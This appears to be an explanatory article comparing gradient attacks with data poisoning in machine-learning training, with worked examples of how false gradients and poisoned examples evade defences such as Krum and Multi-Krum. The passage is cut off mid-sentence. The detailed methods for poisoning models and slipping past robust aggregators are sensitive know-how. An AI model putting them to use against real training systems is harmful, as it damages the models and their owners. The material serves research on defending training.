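# Gradient attacks and data poisoning: can injected training examples do as much harm as altered gradients?

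## The two attackers and what it means for them to be equal

Anyone who can influence how a machine-learning model is trained can damage the model. Research on such damage has mostly considered two kinds of attacker. A gradient attacker takes part in the training computation and sends false results. A data poisoner can only add examples to the training data. The poisoner has less freedom but does not necessarily do less harm. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, Usunier and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines whether a poisoner can do as much harm as a gradient attacker to neural networks, and the answer depends a good deal on what "as much harm" means.

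### How training works

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. It takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns an output, such as the label "dog". Training is the search for parameter values that make the outputs right. Even a small image classifier can have more than a million parameters.

The search needs a measure of error. A loss function takes the parameters θ and one example, and returns a number that is larger the worse the model does on that example. Take a model with a single parameter that predicts y as θx, with the loss ½(θx − y)². For the example x = 1, y = 2, and with θ at 0, the loss is 2. The gradient is the slope of the loss: for each parameter, the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Here it is (θx − y)x, which comes to −2, so raising θ lowers the loss. Gradient descent takes a small step against the gradient. With a step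 size of 0.1, θ moves from 0 to 0.2, the loss falls to 1.62, and the procedure repeats. With a million parameters the gradient is a list of a million numbers (a vector), but the rule is the same:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − γgₜ

where gₜ is the gradient at step t and γ is the step size. Going through the whole dataset at every step would be slow. Stochastic gradient descent instead draws a small random batch of examples, averages their gradients and steps against that average.

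In ordinary training, one organisation holds all the data and computes every gradient. In federated learning, the data stay with their owners, called clients or workers. Google's Gboard keyboard uses this method for next-word prediction. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) describes one round. A central server picks some clients and sends them the current model. Each client trains the model briefly on its own data and returns the change in the parameters. The server combines the changes with a rule called an aggregator, updates the model, and starts again. Much of the theory covers a simpler version in which each client returns a single gradient. The usual aggregator is the plain average. A robust aggregator is designed to limit the effect of false contributions.

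### Convex and non-convex loss

When a model has one parameter, θ, its loss can be drawn as a curve. For example, the loss (θ − 3)² forms a bowl with its bottom at θ = 3. This curve is convex, which means that a straight line between any two points on it never passes below the curve. Wherever the slope of a convex curve is zero, the loss is at its lowest. Linear regression has a convex loss, and so does logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no classification.

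The curve ½(θ² − 1)² has valleys at −1 and 1 and a hump between them at 0. It is non-convex because a line joining the two valley floors passes below the hump. Its slope is zero at all three points. Gradient descent ends at 1 if it starts to the right of the hump and at −1 if it starts to the left. If one valley were deeper, the quality of the result would depend on the starting point.

Neural networks have non-convex losses like this because each layer works on the output of the layer before, so parameters multiply one another. The smallest case has two layers with one parameter each and predicts θ₁θ₂x. On the example x = 1, y = 1, its loss is ½(θ₁θ₂ − 1)². When both parameters equal θ, this becomes ½(θ² − 1)², the curve with two valleys.

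Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) state in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* that honest training converges to a minimum if the loss is convex, and otherwise only to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. This difference also matters to an attacker, who can control where training ends in a convex model by controlling where the gradient is zero. In a neural network, the attacker may make the gradient zero at a very bad set of parameters without training ever reaching them.

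### The two attackers and why one contains the other

A gradient attacker can send the training process any vector in place of a true gradient. Many papers call this a Byzantine attack, after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport and colleagues on computer networks in which some machines behave arbitrarily. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses the broader term "model poisoning", which also covers suppliers who tamper with a model before delivery. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) considers the strongest form of gradient attacker, in which the malicious workers can collude and see everything that passes between the honest workers and the server.

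A data poisoner supplies training examples, and their gradients are then computed correctly. The examples must usually belong to a feasible set, such as images with pixel values from 0 to 255. Boudou and colleagues analyse fixed poisoning, where the attacker chooses all the examples before training starts. Bouaziz and colleagues assume adaptive poisoning, where the attacker chooses new examples at each step based on the current model.

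Every poisoning attack is also a gradient attack. Suppose the poisoner submits an example z at step t. The aggregator receives its gradient at the current parameters θₜ. A gradient attacker who knows θₜ can compute the same gradient and send it directly. The aggregator then has the same inputs, the model moves to the same θₜ₊₁, and the argument repeats at the next step. So a gradient attacker with this knowledge and the same share of the contributions can do anything a poisoner can.

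The open question is whether a poisoner can do everything a gradient attacker can. In the one-parameter model above, suppose θ is currently 0.5 and inputs and labels must lie between 0 and 1. Every permitted example then has a gradient between −0.5 and 0.5, while a gradient attacker can send 1,000. If labels may take any value, the poisoner can produce any gradient too. For example, x = 1 with y = −999.5 has a gradient of exactly 1,000. How far a poisoner falls short of a gradient attacker therefore depends on the model and the feasible set.

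The poisoner also doesn't have to copy each false gradient, as long as training ends with the same model. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that, for a family of convex federated systems, poisoning can bring the model arbitrarily close to any target that a converging gradient attack can reach.

Farhadkhani and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that a gradient attack is more likely to look suspicious than data poisoning. A poisoner can hand over the whole dataset, prove that the computation followed the rules, and insist that the data are honest. Cryptographic proofs of correct computation could hold every worker to a dataset fixed in advance. Boudou and colleagues recommend these proofs against false gradients but note that they do nothing about poisoned data. If poisoning can do equal harm, such proofs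 on their own provide much less safety than they seem to.

### Measuring the attacker's share

Papers on the subject use two measures of how much the attacker controls. The contamination level α is the attacker's share of everything used, so α = 0.01 means one example or gradient in a hundred. The poisoning ratio ε_d, which Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) use in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. The conversion is

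α = ε_d / (1 + ε_d)

When the poisoned share is small, ε_d and α are nearly equal. For example, ε_d = 0.03 gives α ≈ 0.029. The gap is wider for large shares. With 50,000 clean images, a poisoning ratio of 100% (ε_d = 1) means adding 50,000 poisoned images, so half the data is still clean and α = 0.5.

In federated learning, α is usually the fraction of clients that are corrupt, f/n. Theorists assume f is less than n/2 because, in general, no method can guarantee anything once half the clients are corrupt.

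Attacks with the same α can also require different amounts of effort. With α = 0.01 and 50,000 clean images, a fixed poisoner prepares about 505 examples, which the training process uses repeatedly. An adaptive poisoner who supplies one example in every batch of 100 can submit 10,000 different examples over 10,000 steps.

Researchers disagree about what share is realistic. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a quarter of the clients of an app with a billion installations would be 250 million phones, and they put the practical limit for poisoners at about 0.1% of clients. Bouaziz and colleagues consider scraped and user-contributed data, and cite estimates that 5% to 15% of Twitter users were bots. The two figures describe different systems, and neither measures actual poisoning.

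### What the attacker is after

An availability attack aims to make the model useless on all inputs, at worst no better than guessing, which is 10% accuracy for a classifier with ten equally common classes. NIST notes that such attacks are usually detectable from standard performance figures because the damage is so large. Smaller indiscriminate damage can go unnoticed. Shejwalkar and colleagues describe a handwriting model that would have reached 85% accuracy but reaches only 78% to 82% under attack. Without an unattacked model for comparison, its owner may assume the lower figure is the best possible.

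A slow-down attack leaves the model usable in the end but makes training take longer, which costs real money when the model is large.

Targeted attacks change a model's output on a few chosen inputs and leave its general accuracy alone. *Witches' Brew*, a 2021 paper by Jonas Geiping and colleagues, describes an attack that changes a small fraction of the training images almost imperceptibly so that the trained model misclassifies a particular, unaltered test image. Backdoor attacks are similar, but the wrong output appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a small patch. The success of these attacks is weak evidence about availability attacks, because changing one output is much easier than ruining all of them. Most of what follows concerns availability attacks.

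### Comparisons that change several things at once

Published results often compare a strong gradient attack with a weak poisoning attack. The gradient attacker's freedom to send any vector may not explain the whole difference, because the two attackers usually also differ in whether they can react during training, what they know about the model, and how large a share they control.

The study by Shejwalkar and colleagues changes all four. Its poisoner never sees the model, acts once before training starts, and controls up to 0.1% of clients. Its gradient attacker sees the parameters whenever the server selects one of its clients, acts repeatedly, and controls up to 0.01%. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the poisoner lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, while the gradient attacker lowered it to 82.9% with a tenth as many clients. These differences have practical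 reasons. Sending false updates requires breaking into phones, which is expensive, and an attacker who has not broken in cannot see the model during training and so cannot adapt to it. The comparison is a sensible estimate of risk to a deployed system, but it does not show how much of the gap comes from the false gradients themselves.

The two attackers' goals can differ too. In *SoK*, a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that gradient attacks in federated learning are mostly untargeted, while data poisoning is typically targeted.

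Bouaziz and colleagues set out to remove the confusion. In their experiments both attackers act at every step, know the current parameters and the aggregator, and have the same α. Neither sees the honest batch, and both have some data of their own from the same source. The attackers differ only in that one sends a vector and the other sends an example. These conditions make the set-up less realistic, since few real poisoners could watch a model's parameters at every step, and Bouaziz and colleagues concede that it is impractical for now.

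### Three meanings of equal harm

One way to compare the attackers is by the parameters they can reach. Lu and colleagues call a set of parameters w reachable if some choice of poison makes the gradient over all the data zero there:

(1 − α) · g_clean(w) + α · g_poison(w) = 0

where g_clean and g_poison are the average gradients of the clean and the poisoned examples. If the clean average at w is 2 and α is 0.01, the poison has to average −198. A gradient attacker just sends −198, while a poisoner needs examples that have this gradient. The attackers are equal in this sense if poisoning can reach every w that false gradients can. The definition asks only for a zero gradient because the loss may be non-convex, so in a neural network it settles whether training could rest at w and leaves open whether it would arrive.

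Theorists more often compare worst-case guarantees. A training method has a guarantee ρ if, whatever the f corrupt workers do, its expected loss on the honest workers' data exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most ρ. The two attackers are equal in this sense if the best achievable ρ is the same for both, up to constant factors. The 2024 paper by Farhadkhani and colleagues proves that they are equal for a large class of problems. Boudou and colleagues accept that the guarantees are similar for the honest workers' training data, but prove that gradient attackers can do strictly more damage to a model's generalization to unseen data, at least when they make up a third or more of the workers. Because guarantees concern the hardest problem in a class, the two attackers may still do very different amounts of damage on an ordinary problem.

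The remaining way to compare the attacks is to train the same network under each and measure how much accuracy it loses. This comes closest to what a practitioner wants to know, but it tests only particular attacks, so when a poisoning attack fails, a better one may still be found. The result also depends on whether "equal" refers to how much damage the attacks can do or how often they succeed. Bouaziz and colleagues report that poisoning covered the same range of severity as gradient attacks, down to random guessing, but succeeded less often.

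## What an attacker who sends gradients can do

An attacker can set a plain average of gradients to any value by sending a single false gradient. Robust aggregators can stop such crude attacks, but attackers get past many of these aggregators with much smaller vectors that look like ordinary variation among honest workers' gradients.

### One false gradient controls the average

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no linear aggregator withstands even one malicious worker. A linear aggregator multiplies each worker's vector by a fixed non-zero weight and adds up the results:

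F = λ₁V₁ + λ₂V₂ + … + λₙVₙ

The plain average is the case where every weight is 1/n. Suppose worker n is malicious and wants the output to be some vector U. Solving the equation for Vₙ gives the vector to send:

Vₙ = (U − λ₁V₁ − … − λₙ₋₁Vₙ₋₁) / λₙ

The honest contributions cancel and only U remains, which completes the proof.

If 99 honest workers send gradients with mean g, one attacker can make the average of all 100 equal −g by sending −199g, since (99g − 199g)/100 = −g. Training then increases the loss instead of reducing it. Weighting the workers unequally would only change the number 199. Giving the attacker a weight of zero would solve the problem, but the server would have to know which worker to exclude.

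Blanchard and colleagues assume an attacker who sees every honest vector, but an attacker with only a rough estimate of the honest gradient g can do nearly as much harm. If 99 honest workers send g and the attacker, whose own data suggest g + e, sends −199(g + e), the average is −g − 1.99e. The resulting training step still goes uphill whenever the error e is less than half as long as g.

With a larger share of the workers, the attackers can send shorter vectors. If a share α of them all send v, the average is (1 − α)g + αv, and turning it into −g takes

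v = −((2 − α)/α) g

This is −199g for α = 0.01, −19g for α = 0.1 and −4g for α = 0.4.

### Three gradient attacks

Bouaziz and colleagues compare poisoning with three gradient attacks. Gradient ascent is the attack just described, with any strength λ > 0:

(1 − α)g + αv = −λg

The update becomes θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + γλg, so the loss rises at each step if the steps are small.

The orthogonal gradient attack makes the average perpendicular to g:

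((1 − α)g + αv) · g = 0

For small steps, this dot product determines how fast the loss falls. When it is zero, the loss barely changes and training stalls. The attackers can make it zero by sending v = −((1 − α)/α)g + u, where u is any vector perpendicular to g. With α = 0.01, v is −99g + u, so the part pointing against g is about half as long as in the ascent example.

"A little is enough" comes from Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*. For each parameter j, the attackers estimate the mean μⱼ of the honest values and their standard deviation σⱼ, the typical distance from that mean. They then all send

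vⱼ = μⱼ − zσⱼ

where z is a small number, often between 0.5 and 2. They don't need to see the honest workers' values, because the data on the corrupt workers give good enough estimates when everyone's data come from the same source. Baruch and colleagues shift the updated parameters that workers return; the formula here is the version for gradients that Bouaziz and colleagues use.

Suppose the honest gradients for one parameter average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. With z = 1.5, the attackers send −1.4. This has the wrong sign, but if the values follow a normal distribution, about 7% of honest gradients are lower still. For a parameter with a mean of −0.1, the attackers send −1.6, which has the right sign but is sixteen times too large. Honest deviations vary from step to step and largely cancel out, while the attackers' deviations push every parameter the same way at each step. To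 test how large a shift a network can withstand, Baruch and colleagues shifted the parameters of all the workers at once. A shift of half a standard deviation lowered the best accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 59.6% to 28.4%.

They choose z so that the false value becomes the median, the middle value, for each parameter. With 50 workers, 24 of them corrupt, a majority is 26, so the attackers need two honest workers whose values lie further from the mean in the same direction. In a normal distribution, 2 values in 50 lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, which gives z = 1.75. This z is somewhat too large, because only 26 of the workers are honest, and 2 in 26 gives a z of about 1.43. Bouaziz and colleagues instead choose the z that moves the aggregator's output furthest on the attacker's own data. Against a plain average, the output moves by αzσ, so a larger z always moves it further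 and this rule sets no limit on z.

### How Multi-Krum selects gradients

To guard against attackers who send very long vectors, a server might pick the vector with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues show that two colluding attackers can defeat this rule. Suppose eight honest workers send 1, one attacker sends −999, and the other sends −110, roughly the average of all ten numbers. The total squared distance is about 889,000 for −110 and about 1,012,000 for each honest value, so the server picks −110.

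Krum, the aggregator that Blanchard and colleagues propose, ignores vectors far from the others. The server scores each vector by summing the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of workers and f is the number of attackers Krum is set to tolerate. Krum returns the vector with the lowest score. Multi-Krum averages the m vectors with the lowest scores, so it uses more of the honest workers' vectors. In the example with ten workers and f = 2, each score sums six squared distances. The honest vectors score 0, and the false vector, −110, scores about 74,000.

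With 100 workers, ten of them attackers, and f = 10, each score covers 88 neighbours. An attacker's neighbours can include only nine other attackers, so at least 79 must be honest. For gradient ascent, the attackers send −19g, which is 20 times the length of g away from the honest mean. The 79 honest neighbours then add at least 79 × 400 = 31,600 times the squared length of g to each attacker's score. The honest vectors score lower unless they are scattered more than about 18 times the length of g from their mean. For the orthogonal attack, which needs at least −9g, that threshold is about 9 times the length of g. Bouaziz and colleagues found that Multi-Krum largely stopped both attacks when the attackers' share was below its tolerance.

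Multi-Krum's protection fails when there are more attackers than it is set to tolerate. In this version, the server keeps m = n − f − 2 vectors, where n is the number received and f is the number of attackers tolerated. With n = 100 and f = 10, it keeps 88. If there are 20 attackers, only 80 vectors are honest, so at least eight false ones are included in the plain average that Multi-Krum takes as its last step.

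### Why small coordinated shifts pass

Attackers who use "a little is enough" also benefit from this arithmetic. Suppose the honest noise in each of d parameters has standard deviation σ and is independent across workers. When d is large, the squared distance between two honest vectors is almost always about 2dσ², because both contain noise. A false vector μ − zσ contains a shift but no noise, so its squared distance to an honest vector is about (1 + z²)dσ². For any z below 1, the false vectors are closer to the honest ones than the honest ones are to each other. The false vectors are also identical, so the distance between them is zero.

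With 100 workers, ten attackers and z = 0.5, each false vector has the nine other false vectors at distance zero and 79 honest neighbours at a squared distance of 1.25dσ², so it scores about 99dσ². An honest vector scores about 168dσ². Multi-Krum therefore keeps all ten false vectors and discards twelve honest ones, which slightly increases the attackers' share. The false vectors still have the lowest scores for z up to about 1.1.

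Krum does worse because it returns a single worker's vector, and under this attack it picks a false one. When Baruch and colleagues corrupted 20% of the workers and shifted by one standard deviation, Krum lost 66% of its unattacked accuracy on CIFAR-10. A trimmed mean, which discards the extreme values for each parameter, lost 45%. Plain averaging lost only 28%, since it dilutes the shift to a fifth of a standard deviation. They did not recommend averaging, because a single worker can ruin it by sending −199g.

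### Dimension and heterogeneity

How far an attacker can shift a gradient depends on how long the honest noise is compared with the true gradient, g. Every parameter adds its own noise, so an honest vector is typically √d·σ from the mean. With a million parameters and σ = 0.01, that distance is 10. If g has length 1, attackers can add a shift ten times as long as g and still be no further from the mean than a typical honest worker. They could even put the whole shift into one parameter, changing it by a thousand times its normal noise, because Krum uses only the total distance.

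Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee for Krum holds only if η√d·σ is smaller than the length of g, where η depends on n and f. For 100 workers and f = 10, η is about 21, so σ in this example would have to be below 0.00005. Larger batches reduce σ, but only by the square root of the batch size, so each worker would need batches about 43,000 times as large. The true gradient also shrinks as training approaches a flat region, so the condition becomes harder to meet and attackers have more freedom towards the end.

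An attacker can exploit differences between honest workers' data even when their gradients contain no random noise. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gives the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust when it selects all its vectors from one set of scores, but also constructs a bad case for it. In a version with ten workers, six honest ones send 0, two honest ones with unusual data send −1, and two attackers send 0.99. The attackers are slightly closer to the majority than the two unusual workers are, so if the server keeps eight vectors, it discards the two honest −1s. The output is then about +0.25, while the honest average is −0.25.

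In a common defence called worker momentum, each worker sends a running average of its recent gradients. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) prove that momentum removes the lasting error due to random batches, but that the error due to heterogeneity is unavoidable for the methods they study.

### What recent aggregators achieve

Newer defences are designed to make honest vectors more alike before checking for outliers. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025), a software library for testing robust training, includes two such methods. Nearest-neighbour mixing replaces each vector with the average of those closest to it, and bucketing averages small random groups. The library's version of the "a little is enough" attack searches for the most damaging z. González and colleagues judge each defence by its worst result over several attacks, which is sensible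 because a defence often does well against one attack and badly against another.

*FedTether* (Al-Masri, 2026) tested three attackers among ten clients on CIFAR-10 with heterogeneous data. Under a small-shift attack, Multi-Krum did worse than plain averaging, with 38.7% accuracy against 68.1%. When the attackers sent large random noise, Multi-Krum reached 72.6% and averaging 9.4%, about the level of guessing. The paper's own method, which reduces the weight only of clear outliers, reached 68.5% under the small shift and 72.4% under the noise. But the attackers did not coordinate or adapt to the defence, so the small-shift result is weak evidence of what a determined opponent could do.

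Coordinated attacks still do considerable damage. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026) reports tests in which 8 of 20 workers were corrupt and the data differed greatly between workers. The server used nearest-neighbour mixing and then a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors. Under the "a little is enough" attack, four training methods reached between 20% and 61% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Byz-DM21, one of the four, fell from 75.8% without attackers to 55.8%. The method that scored 61% lost very little to this attack but dropped to 48% when the attackers reversed the sign of their gradients.

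Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, combine bucketing and a geometric median with Muon, an optimizer that evens out the strength of an update across the directions of each weight matrix. Five of their 25 workers were malicious, and the attacker tried four false messages against the current aggregator before choosing one. Accuracy fell from 88.7% to 10.0% with averaging and from 88.1% to 36.5% with the geometric median, which prevented complete failure but still left severe damage. Against their milder attacks, averaging did as well as the geometric median or better. Differences between the workers' data mattered here too. When eight malicious workers sent a negative multiple of the honest mean, accuracy was 90.1% if the workers had similar data and 69.1% if their data differed strongly.

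Another group of aggregators checks every direction in parameter space instead of one parameter at a time, so their worst-case error doesn't grow with the number of parameters, d. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (2023) presents HiDRA, the first effective attack on them, which causes about as much error as the theory allows. Many of these aggregators need memory proportional to d², which is a trillion numbers for a million parameters. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) uses a newer one, RandEigen, whose running time grows almost linearly with d.

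### What a data poisoner would have to imitate

A poisoner who wants to copy these attacks has to match both the direction and the size of the false vectors. Size is the harder part against plain averaging. Suppose a poisoner with α = 0.01 finds examples whose gradients point exactly opposite to g and are ten times as long. The average is then 0.99g − 0.1g = 0.89g, and training continues at 89% of its normal speed. The gradients would have to be 99 times as long as g to stop training, and 199 times as long to reverse it at full strength.

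Such long gradients are useless against Multi-Krum because the server discards them. The vectors used in the "a little is enough" attack are about as far from the mean as ordinary honest gradients, so their size is less of an obstacle. But the poisoner has to find an example whose gradient deviates by roughly the right amount, and in the right direction, for most of a million parameters at once.

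## Why the two attacks are equivalent in convex training

If an attacker moves the minimum of a convex loss to a bad point, ordinary training will then bring the model to that point. Farhadkhani and colleagues based their 2022 equivalence proof on this fact.

Researchers already knew that poisoned data could do serious damage to convex models. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, describes an attack on a classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. The attacker starts with one candidate example, keeps its label fixed, and repeatedly adjusts the input to increase the trained model's error. Such searches often get stuck at a poor solution. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020), Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing a target model first. Their attacker trains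 a model on the clean data and the poison so far, finds the example on which that model's loss most exceeds the target's, adds that example, and trains again. They proved that the model converges to any attainable target. Its distance from the target shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of poisoned examples, so halving the distance takes four times as many. Their result covers a single model trained on pooled data, and they did not compare poisoning with false gradients.

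### Personalised federated learning

The equivalence theorem concerns a version of federated learning in which each user i has a model of their own, θᵢ, as well as a share in a global model, w. An autocompletion system might work this way, since people write differently but still have a lot in common. Training minimises

Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θᵢ) + λ Σᵢ ‖w − θᵢ‖²

where ℓᵢ is the loss of user i's model on user i's data. The second sum is a penalty for differing from the global model, and λ sets its strength. A user with little data ends up with a model close to w, while a user with a lot of data can mostly ignore w. As λ grows without limit, all the models merge and the system becomes ordinary federated learning.

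At each step, the server sends the global model w to the users. Each user updates their own model θᵢ and returns the gradient of their penalty term with respect to w, which is 2λ(w − θᵢ). The server adds these gradients and moves w in the direction opposite to the sum. w stops changing when the sum is zero, which happens when w is the average of the users' models. A user's data therefore affect the global model only through θᵢ.

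### The theorem

Farhadkhani and colleagues compare a gradient attacker with a poisoner when each controls one user's account. Their theorem has five conditions:

- Every user's loss ℓᵢ is convex.
- The penalty is the squared distance above, the plain distance λ‖w − θᵢ‖, or a smooth version of the plain distance, λ√(1 + ‖w − θᵢ‖²).
- The step size is constant.
- The gradient attack converges, meaning that the false gradients settle towards a fixed vector.
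- Learning is "locally PAC*", meaning that a user with enough data gets the model that generated the data.

Under these conditions, for any target model and any data from the other users, some converging gradient attack brings w to the target if and only if, for every ε > 0, the attacker can submit a dataset that puts the minimum within ε of the target.

The two attackers can reach the same models, even though the poisoner's data stays fixed while the gradient attacker can choose a new gradient at every step. But the theorem only establishes that a suitable poisoned dataset exists. That dataset depends on the other users' data, which the attacker may not know.

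The convergence condition excludes some gradient attacks. An attacker who keeps alternating between two false gradients can make the model oscillate forever. A fixed dataset can't do this in convex training with a small constant step size, because the minimum of its loss doesn't move. The theorem is also only about where training ends, so it doesn't cover attacks that just slow training down.

With the squared penalty, the gradient attacker can send any vector. With the other two penalties, an honest user's gradient is never longer than λ. The theorem limits false gradients to the same length because the server could easily recognise and ignore longer ones.

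### Local PAC* learning

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a concept in learning theory from a 1984 paper by Leslie Valiant. The asterisk marks a version without Valiant's complexity requirements. Suppose an honest user has a preferred model θ†, draws random inputs, and labels them with θ†, perhaps with noise. Learning is locally PAC* if, for any ε and δ and whatever the other users submit, the user's learned model lies within ε of θ† with probability at least 1 − δ once the user provides enough examples. The number needed may depend on what the others submit.

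Users would want a system to have this property, because otherwise an active user might never get a model that suits them. But the property also lets an attacker make their own local model take a false value. The attacker can use the false model to label their data, and the system will treat them like an honest user with unusual preferences.

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that linear and logistic regression are locally PAC* when the inputs are bounded and vary in every direction. In their proof, the pull of k examples towards θ† grows in proportion to k, while the error from random noise grows no faster than k^(3/4). With 16 times as many examples, the pull is 16 times as strong, but the bound on the error is only 8 times as large. The penalty's pull doesn't grow with k, so the pull of enough examples outweighs it.

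The argument depends on summing the losses of a user's examples. Several earlier personalised systems average them, so that a user with 60,000 examples has no more weight than a user with ten. Farhadkhani and colleagues defend the sum with a test on small images of clothing, in which one user had 60,000 images and ten others had ten images each. With 60% of the labels randomised, the global linear model reached 80% accuracy with sums and 55% with averages. Summing also helps attackers, because their influence grows with the amount of data they submit.

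### From a false gradient to a dataset

The proof converts a gradient attack into a dataset through a false local model. For example, suppose three honest users and one attacker train a model with a single parameter w, using the squared penalty and λ = 1. The honest users have so much data that their own models stay at 0. Without the attacker, w would be 0, but the attacker wants it to be 5.

When w is 5, each honest user sends 2(5 − 0) = 10, which makes 30 in total. The model stays at 5 only if the attacker sends −30, so this is the value to which any successful gradient attack must settle. The attacker can simply send −30 at every step. With a step size of 0.1, the update is

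w ← w − 0.1(6w − 30)

and w moves from 0 to 3, 4.2, 4.68 and 4.87, and on towards 5.

Convexity makes this work from any starting point. A constant false gradient g affects training the same way as adding g·w to the honest users' loss. In the example, the sum is 3w² − 30w, which is lowest at w = 5. In general, if every honest user's model is set to its best value for each w, the honest loss is convex in w. Adding the linear term g·w keeps it convex, so the point where the gradients cancel is the minimum.

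Next, the attacker replaces the false gradient with a false local model. A user with model θ sends the gradient 2(w − θ), so the attacker solves 2(5 − θ) = −30 and gets θ = 20. The average of 0, 0, 0 and 20 is 5. An attacker who keeps their model at 20 sends −40 when w is 0 and −34 when w is 3, instead of the constant −30, but training still ends at w = 5. This step also needs convexity, because the false model matches the false gradient only at w = 5. That match only makes the slope zero there, and in a non-convex model, training might never reach that point.

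For some penalties, the attacker can match the limiting gradient only approximately, which leaves a small slope at the target. The loss in the theorem curves upwards around its minimum, so a small slope means the minimum is close to the target.

The last step turns the false model into data, and it is where the proof uses local PAC* learning. The attacker labels examples with the model 20. In linear regression, the input x = 1 gets the label y = 20, and each copy of this example adds ½(θ − 20)² to the loss. The penalty pulls θ back towards the honest users. With k copies, the minimum is at

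θ = 20k / (k + 1.5) and w = 5k / (k + 1.5)

One copy brings w to 2, ten copies to 4.35, a hundred to 4.93 and a thousand to 4.99. If the system averaged the losses, w would stay at 2 even with a thousand copies.

Finally, a small error in the attacker's local model causes only a small error in w. Convexity makes the minimum unique, so the loss of any global model more than ε from the intended one exceeds the minimum by at least some fixed gap. With enough data, the attacker's learned model comes so close to the false model that the penalties change by less than a third of this gap, which is too little to move the minimum more than ε away.

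The other direction of the theorem is easier, because a gradient attacker can always copy a poisoner. The attacker only has to hold fixed the local model that the poisoned data would produce and send that model's gradients.

*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022), a later survey of such results, concludes that for personalised linear and logistic regression, securing training against poisoning is as hard as securing the aggregation of gradients.

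### One example can be enough

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that in linear regression with the squared penalty, an attacker can move the global model exactly to any target with a single training example.

The gradient of an example (x, y) is again (θx − y)x. When θ is 20 and w is 5, the gradient of the attacker's penalty with respect to θ is 2(20 − 5) = 30, so the example needs a gradient of −30 to cancel it. The point x = −30, y = −601 has this gradient, because the model predicts 20 × (−30) = −600, which gives an error of −600 + 601 = 1 and a gradient of 1 × (−30) = −30.

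To confirm that nothing else moves, note that the best w for any θ is θ/4, which makes the gradient of the penalty 2(θ − θ/4) = 1.5θ. Adding the gradient of the example gives

1.5θ + 900θ − 18,030 = 0

so θ = 20 and w = 5. The formula printed in the paper would give the point (30, 599), which has a gradient of +30 and pulls the wrong way, but reversing the sign of x before computing y corrects it. The calculation also leaves out a small penalty on the size of θ that the theory includes. With that penalty, the example's gradient would have to be slightly below −30, and a slight change to y would achieve this.

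Such a point is easy to spot when there are many users, because in this construction x grows in proportion to the number of users and y grows in proportion to the square of that number. Against 1,000 honest users at 0, the false model would be 5,005 and the example would be (−10,000, −50,050,001), which a simple outlier check would catch.

The attacker can avoid extreme inputs by submitting more examples. Dividing x and y by 30 divides the loss by 900, so 900 copies of (−1, −20.033) have the same effect as the single point (−30, −601). The number of copies grows with the square of the number of users, and the labels still grow in proportion to it.

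### The counter-gradient attack

A gradient attacker who wants to reach a target has to know roughly what the honest users will send. The counter-gradient attack, which Farhadkhani and colleagues introduce, estimates this from the previous step. The attacker sees how far w moved, knows the step size γ, and knows their own last gradient, so they can work out the honest total by subtraction. They then send the gradient that would put w exactly on the target if the honest total stayed the same:

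gₜ = (wₜ − target)/γ − hₜ₋₁

where hₜ₋₁ is the honest total at the previous step. The attacker needs no honest data and no access to anyone else's individual gradient.

In the example with three honest users, let γ be 0.01. The attacker's first estimate of the honest total is zero, so they send −500 and w jumps from 0 to 5. The honest users then send 30, but the attacker hasn't allowed for this and sends 0, so w falls to 4.7. After that the attacker has a good estimate, and w moves to 5.018, 4.981 and then 5.002 while the false gradient settles towards −30.

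Substituting the attacker's gradient into the update shows why the error shrinks:

wₜ₊₁ = target − γ(hₜ − hₜ₋₁)

The model misses the target only by the change in the honest total times the step size, so the miss shrinks as w settles and the honest gradients change less. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved convergence to any target under the squared penalty when the loss is smooth, the honest users fully optimise their local models at each step, and the step size γ is at most 1/(3L). L is the fastest rate at which the honest total can change as w changes. In the example L is 6, so the proof covers step sizes up to about 0.056.

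A poisoner can also use the gradient attack to work out which labels to inject, because the attack's limiting gradient determines the false model, and the false model determines the labels. A poisoner who never sends a false gradient would have to estimate the total of the honest gradients at the target in some other way.

### Poisoning a digit classifier

Farhadkhani and colleagues tested the whole chain on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Ten honest users had 6,000 images each. The attacker's target was a linear classifier that gets every digit wrong, labelling each 0 as 1, each 1 as 2, and so on up to 9, which it labels as 0. Under the counter-gradient attack with the squared penalty, the distance between the global model and this target fell to zero. The attack worked even though the theorem requires a constant step size and the experiment used the Adam optimiser with a decreasing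 learning rate.

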